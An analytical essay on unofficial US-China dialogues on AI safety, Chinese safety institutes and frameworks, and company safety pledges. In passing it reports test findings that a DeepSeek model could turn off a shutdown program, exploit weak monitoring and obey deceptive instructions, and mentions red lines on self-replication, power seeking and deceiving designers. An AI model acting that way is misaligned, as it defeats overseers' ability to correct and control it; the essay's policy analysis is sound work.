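The political scientist Emanuel Adler studied an earlier case in *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992). Around 1960 a small group of American strategists and scientists argued that missile defences could make nuclear war more likely. A country might be tempted to strike first if it could shoot down the enemy's remaining missiles, and the enemy would build more missiles to prevent this. Members of the group took the idea into the Kennedy administration and explained it to Soviet scientists at the Pugwash conferences, unofficial meetings that began in 1957. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, still rejected limits on missile defence in 1967, but in 1972 his government signed a treaty that allowed each side only two defended sites.

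Matthew Evangelista used Soviet archives and interviews in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) to argue that such contacts had also affected Soviet policy on nuclear tests and conventional forces. He found that American scientists could easily get an official to listen but then had to win over Congress, the military and the next president, whereas Soviet scientists seldom reached the leader but could change policy quickly if they did. In 1986, with Mikhail Gorbachev's approval, an American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up earthquake sensors near the main Soviet nuclear test site, a kind of monitoring Moscow had resisted for decades.

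The scientists probably had more influence on what the governments agreed than on when they agreed it. The states may have been using the scientists. Soviet delegates needed permission to travel and rarely contradicted their government, which valued the meetings as a way to reach Western opinion. Moscow also had military reasons to sign in 1972, since its own missile defences worked poorly and the Americans had begun to build better ones. But a leader who decides to change course needs an already worked-out proposal, and the scientists had supplied one.

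Something similar may apply to Beijing today. At a Brookings event in October 2026, Kyle Chan said official talks matter because they show a "green light from the top in China", according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Without that signal, a Chinese expert may persuade his ministry without changing policy.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Andrew Yao, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in 2023. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, organises them with local partners. Every meeting has ended with a joint statement.

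| Meeting | Main danger discussed | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Uncontrolled development of frontier AI | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Loss of control and misuse | Five red lines, with registration of models and international audits |
| Venice, September 2024 | Global risks that no state can handle alone | Emergency agreements, proof of safety from developers, research on verification |
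| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI that deceives its makers | Safety assurance from developers, verifiable red lines, systems that are safe by design |
| London, 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological misuse by non-state actors | Joint prevention, stronger safeguards, protection of infrastructure |

The Ditchley meeting took place on the eve of the Bletchley summit, and its statement was brief. The Beijing meeting went much further. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out five limits:

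- **Replication and improvement:** no system should have the ability to copy or upgrade itself unless people expressly approve and help.
- **Power seeking:** no system should act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
- **Weapons:** no system should substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or breach the treaties on biological and chemical weapons.
- **Cyberattacks:** no system should be able to carry out, by itself, attacks that cause serious financial loss or comparable harm.
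- **Deception:** no system should be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could or would cross the other lines.

Most of these limits apply to what a system *can* do, even if it has never done it, so a developer can test for the ability before release. But this also makes them very strict, because a model that is good at finding software flaws for a bank's defenders may be able to attack the bank. Other wording is loose enough that a company whose models help to build their successors could say it respects the limit on self-improvement because its staff approve each step.

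The signatories also wanted governments to register the most powerful models and to let a country's products into world markets only if an international audit approved its rules. They asked developers and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. On the second day they presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI. The organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". The signatories included Turing Award winners, and hosts tend to be polite to such guests, so the officials' enthusiasm is weak evidence of what they did next.

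In Venice, the scientists called AI safety a "global public good", meaning something that benefits every country but that no country will supply enough of on its own. According to Noema Magazine's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, they also proposed requiring developers to show their own national authorities that their systems would not cross the red lines. A government could adopt that rule without waiting for a treaty.

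Earlier statements had described a future danger, but the signatories at the Shanghai meeting wrote that some systems already showed "the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' control. They called for global red lines on actions that AI must never take, a looser standard than the Beijing limits on AI's abilities. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* lists two staff members of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, among the signatories. The group again met senior Chinese officials afterwards.

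The London statement put hacking and biological misuse ahead of loss of control. Its signatories warned that, on present trends, people with minimal technical skill would gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year, and that biological misuse would follow soon after. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) notes that loss of control now appeared among the "broader set of challenges ahead". In the English text published by Tsinghua, the scientists asked states to "recognise the common threat" and defined non-state actors as people or groups acting without a government's authorisation, so a state that hacks its rivals can sign without admitting that it does.

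The London statement can't have given the two governments the idea, though its wording is very close to what they were already discussing. Trump and Xi had agreed on an AI dialogue in May, and Bessent had described its aim as keeping powerful models from non-state actors. The scientists may have chosen a subject officials were ready to act on. They may also have been reacting to the same developments as the officials, such as the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model.

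### What the Brookings and Tsinghua teams do

The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue began at a forum in Beijing in July 2019, when Brookings proposed talks on AI and national security. The teams first met that October and had held 14 rounds by June 2026, in person or online, with money from the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation. Meserole recalled that talk of an arms race was already common and that contact between China and the United States was very limited. The organisers started with two countries because they thought norms on nuclear weapons had developed between Washington and Moscow before spreading to other countries.

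The early rounds covered off-limits targets, human oversight, the data used to train weapons, and international norms. The Chinese team proposed grading weapons on five levels of autonomy, from semi-automated to fully automated. By December 2020 both teams had agreed to continue the talks and that AI weapons should comply with the laws of war and operate under appropriate human oversight or control.

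Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution designed many of the exercises. In the Brookings Institution's *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), she explained that she began with simple hypothetical cases to get people away from their scripts. Some involved the accidental use of an AI-enabled weapon, and she wrote them so that readers couldn't tell which country had caused the accident. In later games, Chinese and American players sat on the same team. Each side chose some of the scenarios, and she found that the difference between their choices showed what each side feared most.

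Lu Chuanying, a Chinese cyberspace specialist who played in the games, said that nobody wanted events to get out of control and almost everyone stressed keeping a human in the loop. He came away thinking that both countries should hold back in developing and using military AI. But he doubted that the current technical path would lead to artificial general intelligence, a possibility several Americans took more seriously. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua added that Chinese experts argue fiercely about this among themselves.

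In Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, members of both teams turned to practical measures. Melanie Sisson of Brookings divided a crisis caused by military AI into four phases: its start, the action a machine takes, the effect, and the other state's response. A government can try to prevent the start or prepare for the response. Kahl added a list of possible agreements:

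- Tell each other in peacetime about exercises with drone swarms and other autonomous systems.
- Require a person to authorise any use of weapons when the two countries' ships or aircraft meet.
- Agree on ways to check that a voice or text message on a crisis line is not an AI forgery.
- Promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems.

Kahl also explained why inspectors would struggle to check such promises. The same AI software can run on civilian and military networks, and a drone that uses AI may look exactly like one that doesn't. A government that opened its systems to inspection might reveal their weaknesses. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua worried about weapons nominally under human control whose operators have no real chance to intervene.

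The participants disagree about how much trust such agreements need. Xiao wrote in the same collection that rebuilding basic trust was "the only viable path forward". Edelman said in Geneva in July 2026, after sharing a stage with her, that the dialogue rested on "mutual interest", not trust. By September Xiao had moved closer to Edelman's view, arguing in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) for practical cooperation alongside competition.

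Ryan Hass, who runs the China programme at Brookings, said that some meetings seem to achieve nothing but are followed by sudden advances. He called the official Geneva talks of 2024 "shambolic" because the diplomats hadn't agreed on an agenda. Experts who meet for years can notice early that the two sides don't agree on what to discuss, but only officials can fix this.

### Other channels

The group that met in Thailand has concentrated on testing weapons. In one exercise, a weapon from "Blue-Land" or "Green-Land" kills the other country's pilot because of a faulty algorithm. The players realized that nobody would believe a faulty algorithm was to blame. They then drafted standards for investigating such accidents, so that the injured side could trust that the weapon would stay out of service until it was fixed. The same problem would arise if a swarm of AI agents broke into a foreign network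 by mistake.

Economic talks cover some of the same subjects. According to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025), former officials and experts from universities, think tanks and industry met in Beijing in October 2025 for the dialogue's eighth round. Semiconductors were on the agenda, although official negotiators have kept them out of the AI talks. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, who worked on the report by Bengio and colleagues, also convenes Track II dialogues.

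### What joint scientific texts are evidence of

The Singapore Consensus and the International AI Safety Report are better evidence than Track II texts of what specialists agree on, because far more people contributed to them and their subject matter was mostly technical.

To encourage investment in safety research, Singapore's government organised the exchange behind the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The Singapore Consensus* (2026). The paper describes revenues from frontier models growing by more than 400 per cent in a year, and its contributors want safety research to keep pace. Experts can agree on research priorities more easily than on limits, because a scientist at Huawei and one at an American laboratory can both want better tests for deception without deciding what a government should do when a model fails one.

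The Safety Report has a closer link to governments. The countries at Bletchley asked for it, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser. But Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over the content, so a Chinese nominee's name in the report does not mean that Beijing endorses everything in it. The more than 100 contributors also did not have to agree on how likely a catastrophe is.

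The report has spread a vocabulary for describing AI risks. Fu Ying said the first edition received much attention in China, according to China-US Focus, a website on relations between the two countries. Xiao has used the report's division of risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects in her own proposals. When she recommends that officials discuss AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, she can cite an international scientific assessment, which is safer for a Chinese scholar than citing an American think tank.

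Agreement among these texts is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the same people were involved in more than one of them. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and helped to found IDAIS. Xue Lan and Fu Ying signed the same three IDAIS statements. Xue also sat on the steering committee in Singapore, and Fu chaired the Tsinghua centre that talks to Brookings. A similar sentence in several documents may therefore come from a few people who have persuaded one another rather than from groups that reached it separately.

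### Did unofficial talks lead to the Lima statement?

The sentence on nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima in November 2024 is the best candidate for Track II influence. The points of agreement that Fu and Allen reported in 2020 did not include nuclear decisions. By April 2024, according to a Brookings report that month, the two teams held that humans, "and not AI-enabled systems", must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The principle that Biden and Xi affirmed was almost the same.

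The scope of the sentence supports the view that the experts influenced it. Like their version, it leaves out the actions that inform a nuclear decision, which the Western pledge of 2022 had included. If American diplomats had simply pressed Beijing to accept their own government's text, the result might have been broader.

There was some overlap between the experts and the officials, but the idea may have passed from government to the experts. Kahl was a senior Pentagon official when Washington made the 2022 pledge, and he joined the dialogue after leaving office. There is no public account of a member of either team being present when officials drafted the Lima sentence.

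The agreement can also be explained without unofficial talks. Washington was already publicly asking China for such a promise, which would constrain neither military much, and Biden was about to leave office. Hard bargaining could also have produced the narrow wording, because negotiators who can't agree on everything surrounding a decision often settle for wording that covers only the decision itself.

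Participants' accounts of the dialogue's influence vary. Kahl said in January 2025 that the nuclear principle had "come to light" in the discussions and that the team was proud the presidents had endorsed it, without claiming that the team had caused the endorsement. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation helped fund the dialogue, credited the glossary of AI terms. But the experts had agreed on the principle at least four months before the glossary came out.

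The dialogue most likely helped Washington learn what Beijing would accept. Chinese experts are unlikely to have agreed to publish the principle if they thought their government opposed it, so its publication in April gave American officials reason to think a request was worth making. This contribution was modest, and the Lima sentence might well have been agreed without it. To show that the dialogue did more, a historian would need a Chinese memo that passed on the experts' wording, or a negotiator's account of where the sentence came from.

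A similar claim about the official AI dialogue is harder to check. An anonymous participant told DefenseScoop that without Track II, AI would probably not have been among the results of the presidents' meeting in November 2023, because officials needed to feel comfortable with such a complicated subject before recommending it to their leaders. That is plausible, but he was judging his own work, and ChatGPT had already made AI hard for any president to ignore.

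Experts may matter more for the next steps. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, suggest persuading Britain, France and Russia to adopt the nuclear principle alongside China and the United States, then extending it to other strategic weapons. They propose that Track II meetings first identify those weapons. The day before the two governments announced the incident channel, Sun also called for named departments and a clear list of incidents that require notice, according to China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026). The governments have not published the department names or the list.

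### Who is in the room, and who is missing

The same people often return to these dialogues. Of the 32 people listed as signing the IDAIS statement in Shanghai, 21 had signed at least one of the earlier ones. Meserole would defend this, because trust grew from repeated meetings and dinners, and the in-person contacts of 2019 and early 2020 kept the Brookings-Tsinghua talks going through the pandemic. Xiao similarly favored keeping a stable community of experts. But a small group can also lose touch with the people who would have to carry out its ideas. *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* (Xu and Sun, 2024) argues for a wider range of participants.

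Chinese experts are also less free to speak than Americans are. At the public Brookings event in 2025, a journalist asked how the two countries' military uses of AI differed, and nobody answered at first. Schneider then said that no one there could speak for either military, but that the United States had published policies and the group was still waiting for similar ones from China. Without published policies, it is hard for Chinese experts to explain their government's position. One American told DefenseScoop he assumed that someone at every meeting was collecting information on his team, and that he didn't mind because the report would reach Chinese officials faster.

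His answer works for messages to Beijing, but it doesn't help Americans tell a Chinese scholar's own opinion from an official position. They can still infer that Beijing would probably refuse a phrase that no Chinese participant will accept. Hypothetical countries and mixed teams also let people discuss a mistake without accusing their own army of making it.

Western organisers choose whom to invite, and those running IDAIS mainly invite scientists who already worry about extreme risks. Yann LeCun, who rejects much of the argument about loss of control, is not among the signatories. The signatures therefore show that some eminent scientists in China share the worry, but not how many do. The Brookings-Tsinghua talks include a wider range of views, including those of Lu, who has doubts about general intelligence, so they are a better test of what people with different forecasts can accept.

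The dialogues' record is weakest in their effect on companies. The Beijing signatories asked developers to spend a third of their research budgets on safety, and no leading developer is known to do so. Employees and advisers of Anthropic, xAI, ByteDance and Zhipu have signed IDAIS statements, but as individuals. Two months after its chief executive signed the red lines, Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 to make safety commitments at the Seoul summit. The Beijing meeting may have made it easier for Zhipu to join, though a company that wanted customers abroad had reason enough to do so.

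Engineers may find narrower topics more useful. At the October event, Matt Sheehan suggested technical exchanges on how to test a model that detects it is being tested, and on how to build a test environment that a model can't escape. Companies in both countries need answers to those questions and could use those answers without a commitment from either government.

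## Chinese safety research institutions, and what their work shows

An American engineer who wanted to compare such tests with Chinese colleagues would have no single office to contact, because several bodies in China study catastrophic risk and they depend on different parts of the state.

| Body | What it is | Main backer | Whom it advises |
|---|---|---|---|
| China AI Safety and Development Association | A network of existing institutes | Its members, with unspecified government support | The government; it also represents China abroad |
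| Shanghai AI Laboratory | A large institute that builds and tests models | The state | TC260, among others |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | A research institute | The city and the science ministry | Both |
| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | A safety institute for the capital, under Yi Zeng | The city | The city |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | A state research academy | The industry ministry | The same ministry |
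| TC260 | The cybersecurity standards committee | The internet regulator | Regulators and companies |
| Tsinghua University's institutes | Academic groups, including those of Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Fu Ying | The university | The State Council and ministries |
| Concordia AI | A social enterprise in Beijing | Independent; it has said it takes no government money | Companies and researchers |

### A network in place of an institute

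Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes at Bletchley in November 2023, and some Chinese specialists soon wanted one too. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces what followed. In June 2024, several Chinese panellists publicly welcomed the idea at a Beijing conference. After the Party called for AI safety oversight that July, groups in Beijing and Shanghai began competing for the role, and several websites claimed to represent the national institute. In September, Yi Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations that named a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". No official announcement came until February 2025, when the China AI Safety and Development Association appeared at a side event of the Paris summit.

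Because the Association is a network, the government did not have to choose between the bidders. Canada, France and India had also built their counterparts from existing institutes. The Association's members include Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. A less obvious member is the China Center for Information Industry Development, an industry ministry body with little background in AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may have been included to represent development interests.

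In June 2025, researchers found no sign that the China AI Safety and Development Association had its own staff, research team or budget. Its telephone number was at Tsinghua University, and its website was only in English. Britain's AI Safety Institute, by comparison, had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. Fu Ying wrote that the Association had government support, but it is not clear which department provided it.

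The Association mainly represents China in discussions with foreign institutes and does not test models itself. It also has some presence at home, and in July 2025 it hosted the first plenary session on safety at Shanghai's annual World AI Conference, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. American officials would find it an awkward partner because the US government has put the Beijing Academy on an export restriction list. Singapore has worked with the academy on adversarial testing of AI systems.

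### One launch text in two languages

The Association brought a six-point proposal to Paris. Singer and colleagues reprint it in English and Chinese, and the two versions differ.

| English version | Literal sense of the Chinese |
|---|---|
| "cooperation on AI safety and governance" | Cooperation on AI development and safety governance (发展和安全治理) |
| "set early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks | Give early warning (预警) of such systems |
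| Curb the "proliferation" of dangerous models | Curb their distribution (分发) |
| Combat "the manipulation of public opinion and disinformation" | Combat the making and spreading of false information (虚假信息) |

Both versions use the terms "red lines" (*hongxian*, 红线) and "catastrophic or existential risks". This is evidence against the suspicion that Chinese specialists mention such dangers only to foreigners. Yao told a Shanghai audience in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

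The English version omits "development" and borrows "proliferation" from arms control. The Chinese version omits "thresholds". That may be just a translator's choice, but it matters in practice because an inspector can show that a company has crossed a threshold but has nothing to measure under a general call for early warning.

Documents written for officials are more restrained. The official explanation of the Party's 2024 decision mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. A senior official from Jiangsu province went further in the *People's Daily*, calling for research on "frontier safety technology". According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a state-affiliated think tank, probably CAICT, accepted in late 2025 that very advanced AI might escape control but gave the danger medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. China's arms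 control white paper covered AI's use with dual-use chemicals but not its use with pathogens or in hacking.

Chinese safety research does not include proposals for a general slowdown. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) recounts that Beijing's foreign ministry dismissed the American proposal for a slowdown as "fearmongering". Chinese researchers have kept a narrower version of the idea, in which a developer halts one model that has become too dangerous.

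### The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework

That narrower idea is part of the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI first published in July 2025 and revised a year later. This framework is separate from TC260's and is meant for the companies and laboratories that build the most capable models. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) at Concordia AI and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu) adapt the revised version to open-weight models, whose files anyone can download.

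The revised version has red lines for cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control. Its yellow lines are early signs that a developer needs stronger safeguards. The developer then places each model in one of three zones:

- **Green:** release with standard precautions.
- **Yellow:** release only with extra safeguards and authorisation.
- **Red:** suspend release and, if necessary, development.

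To choose a zone, the developer considers where the model will run, who might cause harm with it and what it makes possible. Suppose a model can find flaws in hospital software. If customers can use it only through the company's own service, staff can watch for suspicious requests and close accounts. If the company publishes the model's weights, a skilled group can remove the refusals and pass the altered copy to people who couldn't have made it themselves. Tse and colleagues so argue that an open-weight model should be treated as crossing the same threshold at a lower level of ability. The available safeguards for open-weight models are weak. Researchers have used further training on as few as ten unrelated examples to defeat some of the best methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge.

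The developer also has to judge how well society could withstand the harm. A model that helps with virus design is less dangerous where every DNA supplier screens its orders. But a downloadable model is available in all countries at once, so a cautious developer would have to judge the risk by the least prepared country.

The framework leaves a lot to judgement. Tse and colleagues recommend weighing all the factors together, without a separate test for each, so two honest reviewers could put the same model in different zones. They also leave loss of control out of the open-weight version, because they see no substantial evidence that publishing a model's files makes loss of control more likely. That is debatable, because if a published model resisted correction, its developer could not recall the copies.

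### What the tests have found

The laboratory's first results appeared in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). Researchers tested recent models for seven risks, including self-replication, deception and collusion between AI systems, and Concordia AI ran the biological and chemical tests. No model crossed a red line, and none reached the yellow zone for cyberattacks. Most models reached the yellow zone for persuasion, and for most models the researchers could not rule out the yellow zone in biology and chemistry.

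*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that by February 2026 the laboratory had added 17 difficult hacking scenarios to its tests, as well as a method that sets attacking and defending systems against each other to repair flaws.

Concordia AI runs its own monitoring platform, and its recent findings are less reassuring. In May 2026, its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August, the newsletter reported that Concordia AI's risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Some of the rise may come from changes in how the platform measures risk, because a new version launched in July.

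In October a Chinese safety group tested DeepSeek's latest model and found stronger controls than in earlier versions. The model could still turn off a shutdown program, exploit weak monitoring and, on long jobs, obey deceptive instructions (AsiaOne, *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, 2026). This result is a reason to doubt that the circuit breakers TC260 recommends would always work.

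CAICT's tests carry more official weight because the industry ministry backs them. In 2026 CAICT widened its safety benchmark to include frontier risks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. But companies choose whether to register, and CAICT had anonymised most of its earlier results, according to Ding's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Customers therefore can't tell which company's model did badly, and companies have little to fear from a poor score.

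New institutes do not always add capacity. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a large set of safety tests published by the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Twenty of its authors list the institute as an affiliation, and 17 of those also list Zeng's laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, so much of the institute seems to be an existing research group under a second name.

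British and American testers differ from Chinese ones mainly in when they see a model. In late 2024, the British and American government institutes tested an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model before release, under voluntary agreements. Little public evidence suggests that state testers in China have similar access. They can examine an open-weight model without anyone's permission, but only after the company has published it and can no longer withdraw it.

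The testing tools differ less, and Shanghai AI Laboratory has used Inspect, free testing software from the British institute, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* A lack of computing power is a bigger obstacle. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a view that the chip shortage reduces the testing Chinese developers do. If so, American export controls have reduced the testing of some of the models that worry the US government.

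### Counting the papers

Concordia AI counts Chinese technical papers on frontier AI safety for its regular survey of the field, whose latest edition came out in July 2026. An earlier edition, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), reported an average of nearly 15 papers a month over the previous six months, a substantial share of them from 11 groups. The count was about 36 in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

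Output has nearly quadrupled in about two years, but the two later figures are for single months, and a conference deadline can bring many papers out at once. AI research as a whole has also grown quickly, so safety's share of it may have risen much less. Still, the trend shows that more Chinese researchers know how to do this work.

Most of the groups are at universities. This affects what they can safely publish because, as Singer and colleagues point out, the presidents of Chinese universities are generally Party officials. A professor can more easily report that a model gives dangerous chemical advice than that a ministry ignored the finding. According to EconoTimes, general donation figures do not show how much money reaches independent researchers.

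### What companies promised and what they publish

Chinese companies have made two sets of safety promises. At Seoul in May 2024, Zhipu joined foreign companies in promising to publish a safety framework with risk thresholds, and 01.AI and MiniMax had joined by the Paris summit. In December 2024, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent were among 17 signatories to a domestic pledge from an industry alliance that the industry ministry guides. The domestic pledge covers safety teams, testing and transparency, but omits the strictest Seoul promise, which was not to develop or release a model if the company could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

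Chinese companies have lagged in publishing safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies, none of them Chinese. The list includes South Korea's Naver and the Emirati company G42, so the practice was not limited to American companies. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) found a policy to examine at each of five American companies, but none at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

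But having a policy is a modest achievement. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every framework it assessed below 25 per cent on defining how much risk the company would accept. A Chinese official told that Chinese companies lack thresholds could fairly ask how clear American companies' thresholds are.

Z.AI came closer to keeping its Seoul promise in November 2026, when it helped write the open-weight framework. But the framework makes recommendations to developers in general and does not commit Z.AI to following them.

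Published safety test results are also scarce. The American research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that only 31 of these models had a published safety result, and nine models had one by launch day. DeepSeek, for example, released its R1 model in January 2025 and discussed its safety in *Nature* that September.

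These figures are a poor measure of how well companies have kept the pledge. Many of the releases predate it, some were probably models too small to need testing for bioweapons risk, and companies may have run tests without publishing them. A fair comparison would count American companies' results the same way and include only the most capable models from each country. Still, companies that pledged transparency should have published more than nine timely results.

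In October 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter reported that ByteDance had set up a safety department and that Moonshot had curbed its Kimi model's ability to help with cyberattacks. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, argues that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a secondary concern. Foreign customers are one likely reason. A bank in Singapore, for example, has to justify its choice of model to its regulator.

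### Concern or standing abroad

MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* lists the founding of the Association as a hopeful sign. The China Media Project warns that the Party's aim of using AI as a source of national strength seriously constrains companies and scientists. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese laboratories tend to treat safety as a matter of compliance and that regulators focus on content.

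The Association fits the sceptical view best. It debuted abroad, it had an English website and no visible budget, and the Chinese version of its name puts development first. In the article announcing it, Fu defended open-weight models, on which many Chinese companies have built their business, against Yoshua Bengio's warnings. Singer and colleagues think the Association's leading members are genuinely worried about catastrophe, but attribute the government's support mostly to a wish to take part in global discussions.

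TC260's work is much harder to explain as an attempt to win prestige abroad. In 2026 it set up a working group on AI safety under the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, with vice-chairs from CAICT, the national cyber emergency centre, and police and security bodies, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. It has also published a 90-page report on AI agents that proposes eight new standards. Most of the report concerns ordinary faults such as data leaks, but it also covers limits on an agent's autonomy and ways for people to intervene, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Few foreigners will read a Chinese standards report, and publishing DeepSeek's failures doesn't flatter China.

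It is harder to establish whether the specialists change policy. China's leading research laboratories and technical institutes helped write TC260's safety framework, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), so they do influence guidance. Singer and colleagues think the Association's circle may have influenced Xi's call for monitoring and early warning at the Politburo session of April 2025. But Xi could have heard the same ideas from his security agencies, and the Politburo does not publish its briefing papers.

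A permanent testing staff and a right for testers to see models before release would be better evidence, because a government that wanted only a seat at foreign meetings would have no need to accept the spending and delay they involve. The Association had neither when Singer and colleagues examined it, and CAICT still relies on volunteers.

The best example of a delayed release is Z.AI's GLM-5.3, released in August 2026. Citing dual-use risks, the company first let selected security partners test the model in controlled conditions. It then widened access through its own service and published the model files only after finishing its safety evaluations, according to Tse and colleagues. Sceptics can point out that Z.AI helped to write this account and that withholding the files may have brought it paying customers. The case would be stronger if an outside tester had published the result that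 caused the delay.

Z.AI was also the first Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments, which makes GLM-5.3 the best candidate for a Chinese release that foreign safety ideas changed. However, the company gave the model's abilities as the reason for how it released the model, and did not cite the commitments.
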